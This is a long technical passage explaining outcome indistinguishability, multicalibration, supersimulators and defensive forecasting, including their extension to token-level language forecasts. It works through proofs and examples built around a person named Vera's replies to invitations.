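Suppose again that half of Vera's invitations are for the evening and that she accepts 10% of these and 90% of the others. Let $\varepsilon$ be 0.1, and let the class contain one test for yeses to evening invitations and one for yeses to daytime invitations. Both forecasts start at 0.5, so the evening test has a gap of $0.5\times(0.5-0.1)=0.2$. The first correction lowers the evening forecast to 0.4 and the gap to 0.15. The second lowers the forecast to 0.3 and the gap to 0.1, so the test no longer succeeds. Two more corrections raise the daytime forecast to 0.7, and the procedure stops. Both forecasts are still off by 0.2, the largest error that a gap of 0.1 allows when each group contains half of the invitations.

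To see why the procedure always stops, consider the mean squared distance from the true probabilities,

$$\Phi=\mathbb E\big[(g(x)-p(x))^2\big].$$

It is at most 1/4 at the start, because no probability is more than 1/2 away from 1/2. Since $y$ equals $g(x)$ on average, a successful test has $\mathbb E[c\,(g-p)]>\varepsilon$. The correction therefore changes the squared distance to

$$\mathbb E\big[(g-p-\varepsilon c)^2\big]=\Phi-2\varepsilon\,\mathbb E\big[c\,(g-p)\big]+\varepsilon^2\,\mathbb E\big[c^2\big]\;\le\;\Phi-2\varepsilon^2+\varepsilon^2=\Phi-\varepsilon^2 .$$

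Moving the result back into the range from 0 to 1 can't increase the distance, since $g$ is in that range. Each correction therefore lowers $\Phi$ by at least $\varepsilon^2$. Since $\Phi$ starts at 1/4 or less and can't become negative, there are at most $1/(4\varepsilon^2)$ corrections, which is 25 for an error of 0.1 and 2,500 for an error of 0.01. In the example, $\Phi$ falls from 0.16 to 0.04.

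The developer can estimate the gaps from Vera's replies alone, without knowing $g$ or $\Phi$, yet every correction brings the forecasts closer to her true probabilities on average. By contrast, a forecaster that only has to be calibrated can reduce its calibration error by stating probabilities that its own information shows are wrong.

The finished forecaster consists of at most $1/(4\varepsilon^2)$ weight functions and some arithmetic to combine them. If the tests are circuits with $s$ logic gates, the forecaster's size is on the order of $s/\varepsilon^2$. This bound doesn't depend on Vera. A Bayes mixture is close to her only if one of its components is, but the regularity lemma holds without any candidate that resembles her.

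Checking indistinguishability also takes far fewer replies than checking distributional matching. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on the error of averages, about 15,000 independent replies are enough to estimate the gaps of a million tests to within 0.05 with 99% confidence, and about 26,000 are enough for a trillion tests. The number of replies needed grows with the logarithm of the number of tests and doesn't depend on how many different messages Vera could send. These figures are for checking one finished forecaster; during construction, each new search needs fresh data or a more careful analysis.

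The lemma limits the size of the forecaster, but it doesn't make the successful tests easy to find. A developer can try every test in a small class. For a large class, they need a learning algorithm to find a function in the class that predicts the current forecaster's errors better than chance, and finding one may be hard.

The same procedure works at the second level if the weights are allowed to depend on the current forecast, and *Outcome Indistinguishability* also gives a size of order $s/\varepsilon^2$ for that level. A stricter form of multicalibration requires that, for almost every forecast, the error be small among the cases that received it. The standard bound for this form is on the order of $1/\varepsilon^4$ weight functions.

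Known constructions of multicalibrated forecasters also grow exponentially with the number of possible outcomes, as Dwork and Tankala (2025) note in *Supersimulators*. Counting the possible forecasts shows why. If all probabilities are multiples of 0.1, there are 11 possible forecasts for a yes-or-no reply but 92,378 for a choice among ten replies. Full multicalibration over a language model's vocabulary of tens of thousands of tokens is therefore infeasible with these methods.

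### When tests can run the forecaster

At the third level, a test may run the forecaster on other cases, and each correction adds such a test to the forecaster. The new forecaster contains a copy of the old one for every query in the test. If each test makes $q$ queries, every correction multiplies the size by roughly $q$. *Outcome Indistinguishability* bounds the final size by $s\cdot q^{O(1/\varepsilon^2)}$. With ten queries per test and 25 corrections, the size grows by a factor of about $10^{25}$.

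At the fourth level, tests receive the forecaster's code and may run longer when that code is longer. For cases described by $d$ bits, the bound on the forecaster's size is then $d^{\,2^{O(1/\varepsilon^2)}}$. This bound still doesn't depend on how complicated the truth is, but it is far too large to be practical.

A cleverer construction can't avoid this extra computation in general. One of the lower bounds relies on the problem of counting cliques of size $k$ in a graph, which are groups of $k$ points all connected to one another. On a graph with $d$ points, the best known algorithms take time that grows like $d$ raised to a power proportional to $k$. If this growth is unavoidable, there are third-level tests that run in time about $d^3$ however large $k$ is, but any forecaster that passes them with an error of $1/(100k)$ must run for time about $d^{\alpha k}$, for some constant $\alpha>0$.

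A fast test can check such hard answers because it can query the forecaster about easier problems. The proof uses a series of problems, each slightly harder than the one before. A test for one problem gets the forecaster's answers to the previous one and does only the last step itself. Similarly, someone can check whether the sum of a long list is even by asking whether the sum of all but the last number is even, then accounting for that last number. The forecaster may be wrong on a few cases, so the proof uses problems where the answers to random cases are enough to work out the answer to any case.

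*Outcome Indistinguishability* concludes that when a court uses a program to predict risk, auditors should at least be able to query it. With the same computing time, an auditor who can run the program can carry out much stronger tests than one who has only its past forecasts.

### Passing tests larger than the forecaster

The forecaster in the regularity lemma is larger than the tests it passes. Trevisan and colleagues had already argued that this is unavoidable. For any limit on the forecaster's size, there is a truth that no forecaster within the limit can predict well but a somewhat larger circuit can compute exactly. A test that uses this circuit to predict the reply can tell every forecaster within the limit from the truth.

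Dwork and Tankala noticed that in this argument the size limit is fixed before the truth is chosen. If the truth comes first, one can choose a size that suits it. They proved that for any truth $g$ on strings of $n$ bits, any power $k$ and any error $\varepsilon$, there is a size $s$ and a forecaster no larger than $s$ that passes every test of size up to $s^k$ with error at most $\varepsilon$. They call such a forecaster a supersimulator. For example, with $k=2$, if a thousand gates were a suitable size, a forecaster of that size would pass every test of up to a million gates.

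The proof uses the same corrections, but the class of tests grows along with the forecaster. In each round, the procedure looks for a successful test among those of size up to $s^k$, where $s$ is the size of the current forecaster. If it finds one, the correction makes the forecaster much larger, and the next round allows larger tests. But each correction reduces the squared distance as before, so, allowing for rounding, there can be at most $1/(3\varepsilon^2)$ corrections. When the procedure stops, no test of size up to $s^k$ succeeds. The truth may contain patterns that only very large tests can detect, but there can't be many sizes at which larger tests reveal substantial new patterns.

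The forecaster may be extremely large by then. In an updated version of the work, *Efficient and Private Property Testing via Indistinguishability* (2026), Dwork and Tankala give an example with $k=100$ and $\varepsilon=0.1$ in which $s$ can be as large as $n^{10^{300}}$. A circuit with about $2^n$ gates can compute any function of $n$ bits exactly, so this bound is informative only if a single case takes at least about $10^{303}$ bits to describe. The procedure might stop much earlier for a real person, but nobody could confirm that by trying all the tests of size $s^{100}$.

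According to Dwork and Tankala, the existence of supersimulators was implicit in the fourth-level construction in *Outcome Indistinguishability*. Supersimulators also connect the levels, because a test somewhat larger than the forecaster can contain a copy of it and compute the forecast itself. A forecaster that passes all first-level tests of that size is therefore approximately calibrated once its forecasts are rounded. Passing only smaller tests does not guarantee this.

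### An imitator that passes perfectly and guesses at chance

*Agnostic Learning by Imitating* (Casacuberta, Gopalan and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of how little multiaccuracy can guarantee on its own. Each case is a string of random bits, and the outcome is the last bit. The tests are symmetric functions, which depend only on how many of the bits are 1. A forecaster that always predicts that the last bit will equal the first passes every test perfectly, although the first bit contains no information about the last.

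Suppose each of Vera's invitations lists which of 21 friends are coming, and each friend comes with probability one half, independently of the rest. Vera accepts exactly when Nora is coming. The program forecasts a yes with probability 1 when Omar is coming and probability 0 otherwise. The tests depend only on the number of friends coming and on Vera's reply.

When 14 of the 21 friends are coming, Nora is among them two thirds of the time, and so is Omar. Vera and the program therefore accept equally often, and the same is true for any other number of friends. In symbols, let $x_1$ be 1 if Omar is coming and $x_{21}$ be 1 if Nora is. Then

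$$\mathbb E\big[c(x)\,(x_{21}-x_1)\big]=0$$

for every symmetric $c$, because swapping Omar and Nora changes the sign of the difference but nothing else. The gap is exactly zero on every test. Yet the program predicts Vera's reply correctly only half the time.

A better rule uses only the number of friends who are coming. If more than half are coming, Nora is more likely than not to be one of them. Guessing yes then and no otherwise is right 58.8% of the time. This rule is a symmetric function, so the program predicts worse than a member of the class even though it passes every test in the class.

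The program will turn up without Nora as often as with her, which matters a great deal to her but may not matter to someone who only wants the program to accept the right number of large parties.

### What calibration adds

The program fails a second-level test, because Vera accepts only half the time when it forecasts a yes with certainty. Calibrating the program afterwards, by replacing each forecast with the observed frequency, makes every forecast 50%. But the program then fails the original tests, because Vera accepts large parties more than half the time.

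A forecaster has to be multiaccurate and calibrated at once. To see why this is enough, let $k(x)$ be 1 if the forecast is above one half and −1 otherwise. This is the best guess for anyone who trusts the forecasts. Write the reply as $2y-1$, so that a yes is 1 and a no is −1. Then for every $c$ in the class,

$$\mathbb E\big[c\,(2y-1)\big]=\mathbb E\big[c\,(2p-1)\big]\;\le\;\mathbb E\,|2p-1|=\mathbb E\big[k\,(2p-1)\big]=\mathbb E\big[k\,(2y-1)\big].$$

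The first equality follows from multiaccuracy, which lets us replace the real reply with the forecast when comparing it with $c$. The inequality holds because $c$ lies between −1 and 1. The last equality follows from calibration, which lets us put the real reply back because $k$ depends only on the forecast. So the guesses agree with Vera's replies at least as well as any function in the class does. If multiaccuracy holds only up to an error of $\varepsilon$ and calibration up to $\gamma$, the fraction of guesses that are right is at most $\varepsilon+\gamma$ below that of the best yes-or-no rule in the class.

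A program that forecasts the share of friends who are coming meets both conditions. When 14 of 21 are coming, it forecasts two thirds, and Vera accepts two thirds of such invitations. Its guesses are right 58.8% of the time, as often as those of the best rule in the class. Someone who had noticed that Vera follows Nora would be right every time, but the guarantee doesn't require the program to detect this pattern.

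A forecaster that averages over the 20 friends other than Nora shows how much the calibration error matters. It is also perfectly multiaccurate, but it is more cautious than the one that copies Omar, with an average calibration error of 0.088 instead of 0.5. Its guesses are still no better than chance, so they fall short of the best rule by 8.8 percentage points, exactly as much as the bound allows.

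### Imitating for a class and predicting as well as the class

Agnostic learning means predicting as well as the best rule in a class, up to an error $\varepsilon$, without assuming that any rule in the class is correct. The Omar program suggests that this is harder than producing a multiaccurate imitator. *How Global Calibration Strengthens Multiaccuracy* (Casacuberta, Gopalan and Kanade, 2025) had already given evidence for this by showing that no way of processing a multiaccurate forecaster's output is guaranteed to predict better than chance, even if the best rule in the class is right 75% of the time.

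*Agnostic Learning by Imitating* nevertheless proves that the two tasks are about equally hard. The key is to run the procedure that produces imitators many times, on altered data. Casacuberta and colleagues establish two facts for any class and any fixed distribution of cases:

- Given a procedure for agnostic learning, one can build a multiaccurate imitator with error $\varepsilon$ by running it on the order of $1/\varepsilon^2$ times.
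- Given a procedure that produces multiaccurate imitators, one can predict as well as the class, up to $\varepsilon$, by running it on the order of $1/\varepsilon^5$ times, with an error of order $\varepsilon^2$ in each run.

The second fact is new. The first was already known and follows from the regularity lemma's construction, with the learning procedure searching for successful tests.

Its proof needs imitators that are multiaccurate within chosen groups of cases, such as the invitations to parties that Omar is attending. The ordinary procedure guarantees this only over all cases together. The solution is to keep Vera's real replies inside the group, replace all replies outside it with simulated ones from the previous imitator, train a new imitator on the altered data, and repeat this $T$ times. Outside the group, each imitator is compared with the one before it, so the errors there add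 up to just the difference between the first imitator and the last. The average of the $T$ imitators therefore has an error of at most $\varepsilon+1/T$ on the group.

The main procedure keeps a running average of the imitators produced so far, weighted toward recent ones. In each round, it turns this average into guesses that are close to a definite yes or no wherever the average clearly favors one side. It then groups the cases by these guesses and trains a new imitator that is multiaccurate within each group. The final predictor averages the guesses from all rounds.

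In the example with 21 friends, the first imitator may copy Omar, and the next few may copy other friends who have nothing to do with Vera's decision. But Casacuberta and colleagues show that, within a number of rounds on the order of the number of friends, one of the imitators must depend on whether Nora is coming. The general proof treats the rounds as an online forecasting game for each case, with the imitators' forecasts in place of the outcomes. The running average does almost as well in this game as the best fixed answer in hindsight. Multiaccuracy within the groups then justifies replacing the imitators' forecasts with Vera's real replies.

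For an error of 0.1, the second fact requires on the order of 100,000 training runs, so its main use is theoretical. If no efficient algorithm can predict as well as the best rule in a class, then no efficient algorithm can reliably produce multiaccurate imitators for that class either. A developer therefore can't avoid a hard prediction problem by requiring only that the imitator pass the tests. However, the equivalence is between the two training tasks and doesn't apply to a single finished imitator. Someone who can retrain the program on altered replies can eventually find out about Nora, but a friend who has only the forecasts of the program that copies Omar can't.

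## Defensive forecasting: passing a class of tests on every sequence

The regularity lemma builds a forecaster by finding a test the forecaster fails, correcting the forecaster, and repeating, with all cases drawn from one fixed distribution. Defensive forecasting instead corrects each new forecast for the errors of earlier ones, so its guarantees hold on every sequence, without requiring such a distribution. Vovk, Takemura and Shafer named the method in *Defensive Forecasting* (2005). *Continuous and randomized defensive forecasting* (2007) traces the central idea to Levin and notes that Kakade and Foster, and later Takemura, rediscovered it.

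### A gambler who can't win

Vovk and colleagues think of a test as a gambler who bets against the forecaster. In each round, the forecast $p$ is the price of a ticket that pays 1 if the outcome $y$ is 1 and nothing otherwise. A gambler who buys $s$ tickets gains $s(y-p)$, where a negative $s$ means selling. The gambler starts with one unit of money and may never risk going into debt.

If the forecasts are the true probabilities, the gambler has at most a 1% chance of ever reaching 100 units, so reaching that amount is evidence against the forecasts. Conversely, Ville proved that if the forecasts come from a probability distribution over whole sequences, and that distribution assigns some event a probability below 1%, then there is a betting strategy that ends up with more than 100 units whenever the event happens. So betting strategies can do everything that ordinary statistical tests can.

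Vovk and colleagues prove that a forecaster can beat any such gambler who reacts continuously to the price. Suppose that before each forecast the gambler announces how many tickets $S(p)$ to buy at every possible price $p$, and that $S$ is a continuous function. The forecaster then sets the price as follows:

- If $S(p)=0$ at some price, it states that price, and the gambler doesn't bet.
- If $S$ is positive everywhere, it states 1. The gambler pays 1 for tickets that are never worth more than 1.
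- If $S$ is negative everywhere, it states 0. The gambler sells tickets for nothing.

No other case is possible, because a continuous function can't change sign without passing through zero. The gambler's money never increases, whatever the outcomes are.

### The rule

To pass a whole class of tests, the forecaster uses its past errors as the gambler. A list of features $\Phi(x,p)$ describes the class, and each feature is a number that may depend on the context $x$ and the forecast $p$. After each round, the forecaster adds $(y-p)\,\Phi(x,p)$ to a list of running errors $R$. For example, if one feature is 1 for evening invitations and 0 for daytime ones, its running error is the number of evening invitations Vera has accepted minus the sum of the forecasts for those invitations.

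When the next context $x_t$ arrives, the forecaster multiplies each running error by the present value of its feature and adds up the results:

$$S(p)=\langle R,\Phi(x_t,p)\rangle .$$

A positive $S(p)$ means that past forecasts were too low in rounds that resemble this one. The forecaster then takes these steps:

1. If $S(0)\le 0$, forecast 0.
2. Otherwise, if $S(1)\ge 0$, forecast 1.
3. Otherwise, $S$ is positive at 0 and negative at 1. Find a forecast with $S(p)=0$ by binary search: evaluate $S$ at the midpoint, keep the half in which the sign still changes, and repeat.

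Halving the interval twenty times locates the forecast to within a millionth. Perdomo and Recht point out that an approximate zero is enough, and that each evaluation takes time proportional to the number of features because the forecaster stores only the running errors, not the whole history.

In every case $(y-p)\,S(p)$ is zero or negative for both possible outcomes. The rule ensures only this, and the product is the cross term in the proof below.

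Suppose the two features are the evening feature and the forecast $p$ itself, with running errors of 0.6 and −1.0. Vera has then accepted more evening invitations than forecast, but high forecasts have tended to be too high. For a new evening invitation, $S(p)=0.6-p$, so the rule forecasts 0.6. The running errors become 1.0 and −0.76 if Vera accepts, or 0 and −1.36 if she declines.

### Why the errors stay small

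The proof follows the squared length of the list of running errors. In one round it changes from $\|R\|^2$ to

$$\|R\|^2+2(y-p)\,S(p)+(y-p)^2\,\|\Phi(x,p)\|^2 .$$

The rule makes the middle term zero or negative. If no list of features is longer than $B$, the last term is at most $B^2$, because no forecast is off by more than 1. The squared length starts at zero and grows by at most $B^2$ per round, so by induction

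$$\|R_T\|\;\le\;B\sqrt T .$$

In the example, the squared length is 1.36 before the new invitation. It rises to 1.58 if Vera accepts and to 1.85 if she declines. If the forecast had been 0.2 and Vera had accepted, it would have risen to 2.67, with almost half of the increase coming from the cross term. Without the rule, a run of such rounds could make the running errors grow in proportion to $T$.

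The running errors also control the tests. As in the first section, a test $f$ weights the forecast errors by $f(x,p,1)-f(x,p,0)$. If that weight is a combination of the features, $\langle v,\Phi(x,p)\rangle$ for some list of coefficients $v$, the summed difference between real and simulated replies is the same combination of the running errors, $\langle v,R_T\rangle$. Its size is at most $\|v\|\,\|R_T\|$. Dividing by $T$ gives

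$$\text{gap}(f)\;\le\;\frac{\|v\|\,B}{\sqrt T}.$$

The bound holds for all combinations of the features at once, so it covers infinitely many tests. A forecaster whose gap goes to zero for every test in a class, on every sequence, is called online outcome indistinguishable for that class. If one feature marks evenings and the other marks daytime, $B$ is 1, and the evening test has a gap of at most 0.01 after 10,000 invitations, which is about the gap that chance alone would leave if the forecasts were Vera's true probabilities.

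Vovk, in *Non-asymptotic calibration and resolution*, halves the bound with a small change to the rule. For a yes-or-no outcome,

$$(y-p)^2=(y-p)(1-2p)+p(1-p).$$

Adding $(\tfrac12-p)\|\Phi(x_t,p)\|^2$ to $S(p)$ therefore makes the cross term cancel the first part of the squared error. This leaves only $p(1-p)\|\Phi\|^2$, which is at most $B^2/4$. The added term pulls forecasts slightly towards one half.

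### How many tests the class can hold

The rule uses the features only through their inner products, so it doesn't need to list them. A kernel is a function that computes the inner product of two feature lists directly from the two cases, even if the lists are very long or infinite. For example, one standard kernel covers every decision tree of a given depth over a set of yes-or-no features. But without a stored list, the forecaster has to compare each new round with all the earlier ones, so each forecast takes longer than the last.

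A large class also weakens the bound. If a thousand unrelated yes-or-no tests can all apply in the same round, $B$ is $\sqrt{1000}$, or about 32, and the forecaster needs a thousand times as many rounds to guarantee the same gap as with one test. Farina and Perdomo mention another algorithm whose error grows only with the square root of the logarithm of the number of tests, a factor of about 2.6 for a thousand tests. But it has to go through the tests one by one in every round, which rules out infinite classes.

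### Why the rule can be deterministic

The rule uses no randomness, and its guarantee holds even if Vera sees each forecast before she answers. Exact calibration is impossible under those conditions. It requires tests whose values jump as the forecast changes, whereas step 3 works only with tests that are continuous in the forecast.

Suppose one feature is 1 when the forecast is below 50% and another is 1 when it is 50% or more. If their running errors are 2 and −1, then $S(p)$ is 2 for every forecast below 50% and −1 for all others, so it changes sign without ever being zero. Vera can then make the cross term positive after any forecast by following the adversary's strategy from the impossibility proof, which is to accept when the forecast is below 50% and decline otherwise.

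If the features are continuous, that strategy only drives the forecasts towards 50%. Vovk and colleagues note that every test in the class then gives almost the same result for forecasts just below and just above 50%, and that these forecasts look almost the same to anyone who can measure them only with limited precision.

The guarantee gets weaker as a test gets closer to a sharp cutoff. Vovk analyzes a test that checks the forecasts in an interval and fades in and out around the interval's two ends. For the interval from 40% to 50%, with each edge spread over two percentage points, his rule keeps the summed error below 578 after 10,000 rounds. With edges a tenth as wide, the bound rises to 1,826.

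For tests that jump, the forecaster has to randomize between two forecasts, which can be arbitrarily close together. In the example, it can forecast 50% with probability two thirds and a number just below 50% with probability one third. The average of $S$ is then zero, and the cross term is close to zero on average for both outcomes. Vera must not see which forecast it picked before she answers. *From Fairness to Infinity* uses this step to extend Vovk's rule to any bounded kernel.

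### What a single test lets through

If the class has only one feature, which always equals 1, the running error is the number of yeses so far minus the sum of the forecasts, and $S$ doesn't depend on $p$. The rule then forecasts 1 if the running error is positive and 0 otherwise.

The first forecast is 0, so the running error after the first round equals the first outcome, and the rule forecasts that outcome next. The same happens in every later round, so the rule produces the forecaster from the first section that always repeats Vera's previous answer. Perdomo and Recht derive it this way, but their statement of the rule sends ties to 1, and ties have to go to 0, as they do here.

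Suppose Vera alternates, beginning with a no. The last row of the table adds a second feature, the previous reply (counted as 0 in the first round):

| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vera's reply | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Forecast with one feature | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Forecast with two features | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

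With one feature, the forecaster is certain in every round and wrong in every round after the first. Over eight rounds, the forecasts add up to 3 and the replies to 4, so the averages differ by 1/8. In general they differ by at most $1/T$, which is much smaller than the theorem's bound of $1/\sqrt T$. Vovk and colleagues say that such a forecaster "fulfils his task too well". His Brier score approaches 1, the worst possible, as $T$ grows, whereas a constant forecast of 50% would score 0.25.

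With two features, the forecaster makes its last mistake in round 4. By then the running error is 1 over all rounds and −1 over the rounds that followed a yes. So after a no, $S$ is 1 and the forecast is 1, while after a yes, $S$ is $1-1=0$ and the forecast is 0. These forecasts are all correct, so the running errors stop changing.

The rule is the same in both cases, but how good its forecasts are depends on whether someone included the relevant pattern among the features.

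The forecasts can look ordinary when the class contains many gradual tests. Vovk and colleagues ran the rule on 1,000 simulated coin tosses, using tests that each concentrate on a narrow range of forecasts. Its forecasts were almost indistinguishable from those of Laplace's rule. They then added 1,000 zeros followed by 1,000 ones. The defensive forecasts fell fairly quickly once the zeros began. They rose again once the ones began, but stayed near one half for a while on the way up.

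### The price of sorting by exact forecast

The usual measure of multicalibration is stricter than the running errors of fixed features. It is the largest calibration error within any of the groups, where calibration error counts every forecast value separately. Earlier algorithms keep this error to about $T^{2/3}$ on every sequence, up to logarithmic factors, and *Optimal Lower Bounds for Online Multicalibration* (January 2026) proved that this rate is the best possible in general.

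| Groups | Upper bound | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary calibration) | $T^{2/3-\varepsilon}$, for some tiny $\varepsilon>0$ | $T^{0.54389}$ |
| A fixed number, defined by context only | the same as for ordinary calibration | $T^{0.54389}$ |
| About $(\log T)^3$, defined by context only | $T^{2/3}$ | $T^{2/3}$ |
| Three, defined by context and forecast | $T^{2/3}$ | $T^{2/3}$ |

The second row follows from running a separate calibration algorithm for each combination of group memberships. With three groups, there are eight combinations. This method fails if membership depends on the forecast, because the forecaster would have to know its forecast before it could choose which algorithm to use to produce it.

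The lower bound for three groups is easiest to follow if each invitation comes with a label giving the true probability that Vera will accept. The labels cycle through about $T^{1/3}$ values between 1/4 and 3/4. The first group contains the rounds in which the forecast is above the label by at least a margin of order $T^{-1/3}$, the second contains those in which it is below the label by at least that margin, and the third contains all other rounds.

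A forecaster that often strays from the labels makes errors of the same sign throughout the first group or throughout the second, so they can't cancel. If it strays in a constant fraction of rounds, these errors add up to order $T\cdot T^{-1/3}=T^{2/3}$. A forecaster that stays close to the labels uses each label about $T^{2/3}$ times. Chance then leaves an error of about $T^{1/3}$ at each of $T^{1/3}$ values, and these errors also add up to $T^{2/3}$.

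In ordinary calibration, a forecaster can cancel some of these chance errors by stating false probabilities later. With the two groups for high and low forecasts, those false probabilities add as much error as they remove. Multicalibration is therefore strictly harder than calibration, even with three groups that never overlap.

Ignoring constants, if the running error grows as $T^{2/3}$, it takes about a million rounds to reach an average error of 0.01. For a fixed list of features, the running errors grow only as $\sqrt T$, so it takes about 10,000 rounds.

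### Adding accuracy

Like the forecaster that copied Vera's last answer, the program that copied Omar instead of Nora passed all its tests but guessed no better than chance. *Defensive Boosting for Online Probabilistic Forecasting* (Noarov and Roth, August 2026) showed that one extra test is enough to guarantee accuracy relative to a class of simple predictors. The test checks that the forecast errors are uncorrelated with the forecasts, a condition called self-orthogonality.

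The Omar program fails this test. It assigns probability 1 to a yes on half of the invitations, but Vera accepts only half of those, so $p\,(y-p)$ averages −0.25.

To see why the extra test guarantees accuracy, compare the forecasts $p_t$ with those of any rival $q_t$:

$$\frac1T\sum_t(y_t-q_t)^2=\frac1T\sum_t(y_t-p_t)^2+\frac2T\sum_t(y_t-p_t)(p_t-q_t)+\frac1T\sum_t(p_t-q_t)^2 .$$

The left side is the rival's Brier score, and the first term on the right is the forecaster's. If the forecast errors are uncorrelated with both $p$ and $q$, the middle term is close to zero. The last term can't be negative, so the rival's score can be at most slightly better than the forecaster's.

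The rivals are all weighted sums of the simple predictors, with weights of total size at most $\Lambda$. On every sequence, the forecaster's average Brier score exceeds the best rival's by at most order $\Lambda/\sqrt T$. If "Nora is coming" is one of the simple predictors, the forecaster's average Brier score must therefore approach zero. Self-orthogonality is much weaker than calibration, so the forecaster can achieve it at the $\sqrt T$ rate.

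The Defensive Booster algorithm uses an online learner to look for a predictor that correlates with the recent errors, instead of checking the simple predictors one by one. It combines the learner's output with the self-orthogonality test, then chooses the forecast at which the combined test changes sign, as in the basic rule.

Noarov and Roth also prove a second guarantee, which can force the error almost to zero even when no weighted sum of the simple predictors is accurate. It assumes that whenever the rounds are given weights between 0 and 1 that average at least $\rho$, some simple predictor does slightly better than guessing, with a weighted correlation of at least $\gamma$ with the outcomes.

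The proof uses the weights $w_t=|y_t-p_t|$. For an imitator, $w_t$ is the probability that a reply drawn from the forecast differs from the one Vera sent. Multiplying $w_t$ by 1 for a yes and −1 for a no gives the forecast error $y_t-p_t$. Because the forecasts pass the tests, no simple predictor correlates much with these errors, so none has much of an advantage under these weights. This would contradict the assumption if the average weight stayed above $\rho$.

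If the assumption holds for a $\rho$ of order $\varepsilon$, the error therefore falls below a target $\varepsilon$ after about $1/(\gamma^2\varepsilon)$ rounds, up to logarithmic factors. With a correlation of $\gamma = 0.1$ and a target of $\varepsilon = 0.01$, that is about 10,000 rounds. If Vera's replies are partly random, the assumption fails for small $\rho$, because no forecaster could predict them that well. A developer can then see from the weights in which rounds the simple predictors don't help.

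In experiments on four real streams of yes-or-no outcomes, the Defensive Booster had the lowest Brier score on two, electricity and room occupancy. It practically tied with the best competitor on the third and scored within 0.001 of the best competitor on the fourth. It trains a single simple predictor, whereas the earlier boosting methods each maintain 100 and took 20 to 66 times as long per round.

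### From yes or no to words

An imitator that writes messages needs forecasts over a whole vocabulary. Researchers have known for about twenty years that defensive forecasts exist in this setting. *Defensive forecasting for linear protocols* (Vovk, Nouretdinov and colleagues, 2005) covers outcomes with several classes, and *Predictions as statements and decisions* gives a version by Takemura for far more general outcomes. The difficulty was computing the forecasts efficiently for an infinite class of tests. Farina and Perdomo solved this with Defensive Generation, presented at the 2026 Conference on Learning Theory.

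Their definition of success is the same as for yes-or-no replies, with tokens in place of replies. When the forecaster randomizes, the real and simulated averages are also taken over its private coin flips.

The first step reduces the problem to errors, as before. Write the token that occurred as a list $\vec y$ with a 1 in its own place and 0 everywhere else, and write the forecast $p$ as the list of the $d$ token probabilities. Any test can be written as

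$$f(x,p,y)=\sum_{j=1}^d f(x,p,j)\,\mathbf 1\{y=j\}=h(x,p)\cdot\vec y ,$$

where $h(x,p)$ lists the scores that the test would give to each token. The gap is then the average of $h(x,p)\cdot(\vec y-p)$, so the forecaster passes if its errors are uncorrelated with every $h$ in the class. Farina and Perdomo call this high-dimensional multicalibration. It doesn't involve sorting the rounds by exact forecast.

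The forecaster keeps running errors as before, but $S(p)$ is now a list with one number for each token. To make the cross term harmless, it needs a forecast $p$ such that

$$S(p)\cdot(z-p)\;\le\;0\qquad\text{for every probability distribution } z .$$

This kind of condition is called a variational inequality. With only two tokens, it reduces to the three-step rule.

Suppose Vera can answer "yes", "no" or "maybe", and the only feature is the constant 1. If the running errors are 0.6, 0.2 and −0.8, the only forecast that satisfies the inequality is "yes" with certainty. When the tests don't depend on the forecast, the forecaster can always put all its probability on the token with the largest running error, which is the many-token version of copying Vera's last answer.

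Now add a test that scores each token by the probability the forecast gave to it. On simulated tokens, a forecaster that is always certain gets an average of 1. On real tokens, its average is the share it predicted correctly. It therefore fails unless it is nearly always right. If the running error for this test is −1, meaning that the forecasts have been overconfident, then

$$S(p)=(0.6,\,0.2,\,-0.8)-p ,$$

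and the solution is to forecast "yes" with probability 0.7, "no" with 0.3 and "maybe" with 0. At this forecast $S(p)$ is $(-0.1,-0.1,-0.8)$, so moving probability to another reply can't make the product positive.

This case is easy because $S$ has a simple form. In general, solving variational inequalities is intractable, since it would allow one to compute Nash equilibria of two-player games. Farina and Perdomo avoid the problem by letting the forecaster randomize. It then needs a distribution over forecasts for which the inequality holds on average, up to a small tolerance:

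$$\mathbb E_p\big[S(p)\cdot(z-p)\big]\;\le\;\varepsilon\qquad\text{for every } z .$$

A gradient method finds such a distribution for any bounded $S$, even a discontinuous one. It starts with any forecast. At each step, it moves the current forecast $p$ a small distance in the direction $S(p)$ and returns it to the nearest probability distribution. At the end, it picks one of the visited forecasts at random. The standard regret bound for such methods shows that no fixed $z$ would have done much better on average over the steps, which is the required inequality.

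In round $t$ the method takes about $t^2$ steps, or $10^{12}$ for the millionth token. Farina and Perdomo therefore use a faster algorithm, published in 2025 by Zhang and others and based on the ellipsoid method. The algorithm repeatedly shrinks a region that could contain a distribution $z$ violating the inequality, and the number of evaluations of $S$ grows only with the logarithm of the required precision. With a fixed list of features, the time per token grows only as $\log t$ and polynomially with the size of the vocabulary.

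### How many tokens the guarantee needs

In Farina and Perdomo's language example, the tests score each possible next token by a linear function of a frozen network's features $\Phi(x)$. If $G$ is the largest squared length of $\Phi(x)$ and $\|h\|$ is the square root of the sum of the test's squared coefficients, the average gap after $T$ tokens is at most

$$4\,\|h\|\sqrt{\frac GT}.$$

The proof uses the same induction as before. The error $\vec y-p$ has squared length at most 2, so solving the inequality exactly would give a constant of $\sqrt2$. The larger constant of 4 allows for approximate solutions.

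Suppose there are two features, one for evenings and one for daytime, so that exactly one of them is 1 in any round and $G=1$. A test counts how often Vera uses any of 100 given words in the evening. It has 100 coefficients equal to 1, and $\|h\|=\sqrt{100}=10$. For a gap of at most 0.01, the bound requires

$$\frac{4\cdot10}{\sqrt T}\le0.01,\qquad\text{so}\qquad T\ge4{,}000^2=16\text{ million tokens}.$$

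If Vera wrote 2,000 tokens a day, this would take almost 22 years. After 100,000 tokens of correspondence the bound is 0.13, which is too loose to be of much use if the listed words make up only a few percent of her writing. A test for a single word has a norm of 1 and needs 160,000 tokens to guarantee the same gap of 0.01. The true gap may be far smaller than the bound, as it was for the forecaster with one feature, but a developer can't rely on that.

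The bound depends on the size of the vocabulary only through the coefficients of the test. Adding the test for overconfidence, which has a norm of 1, only raises $G$ from 1 to 2, so 320,000 tokens are enough for a gap of 0.01.

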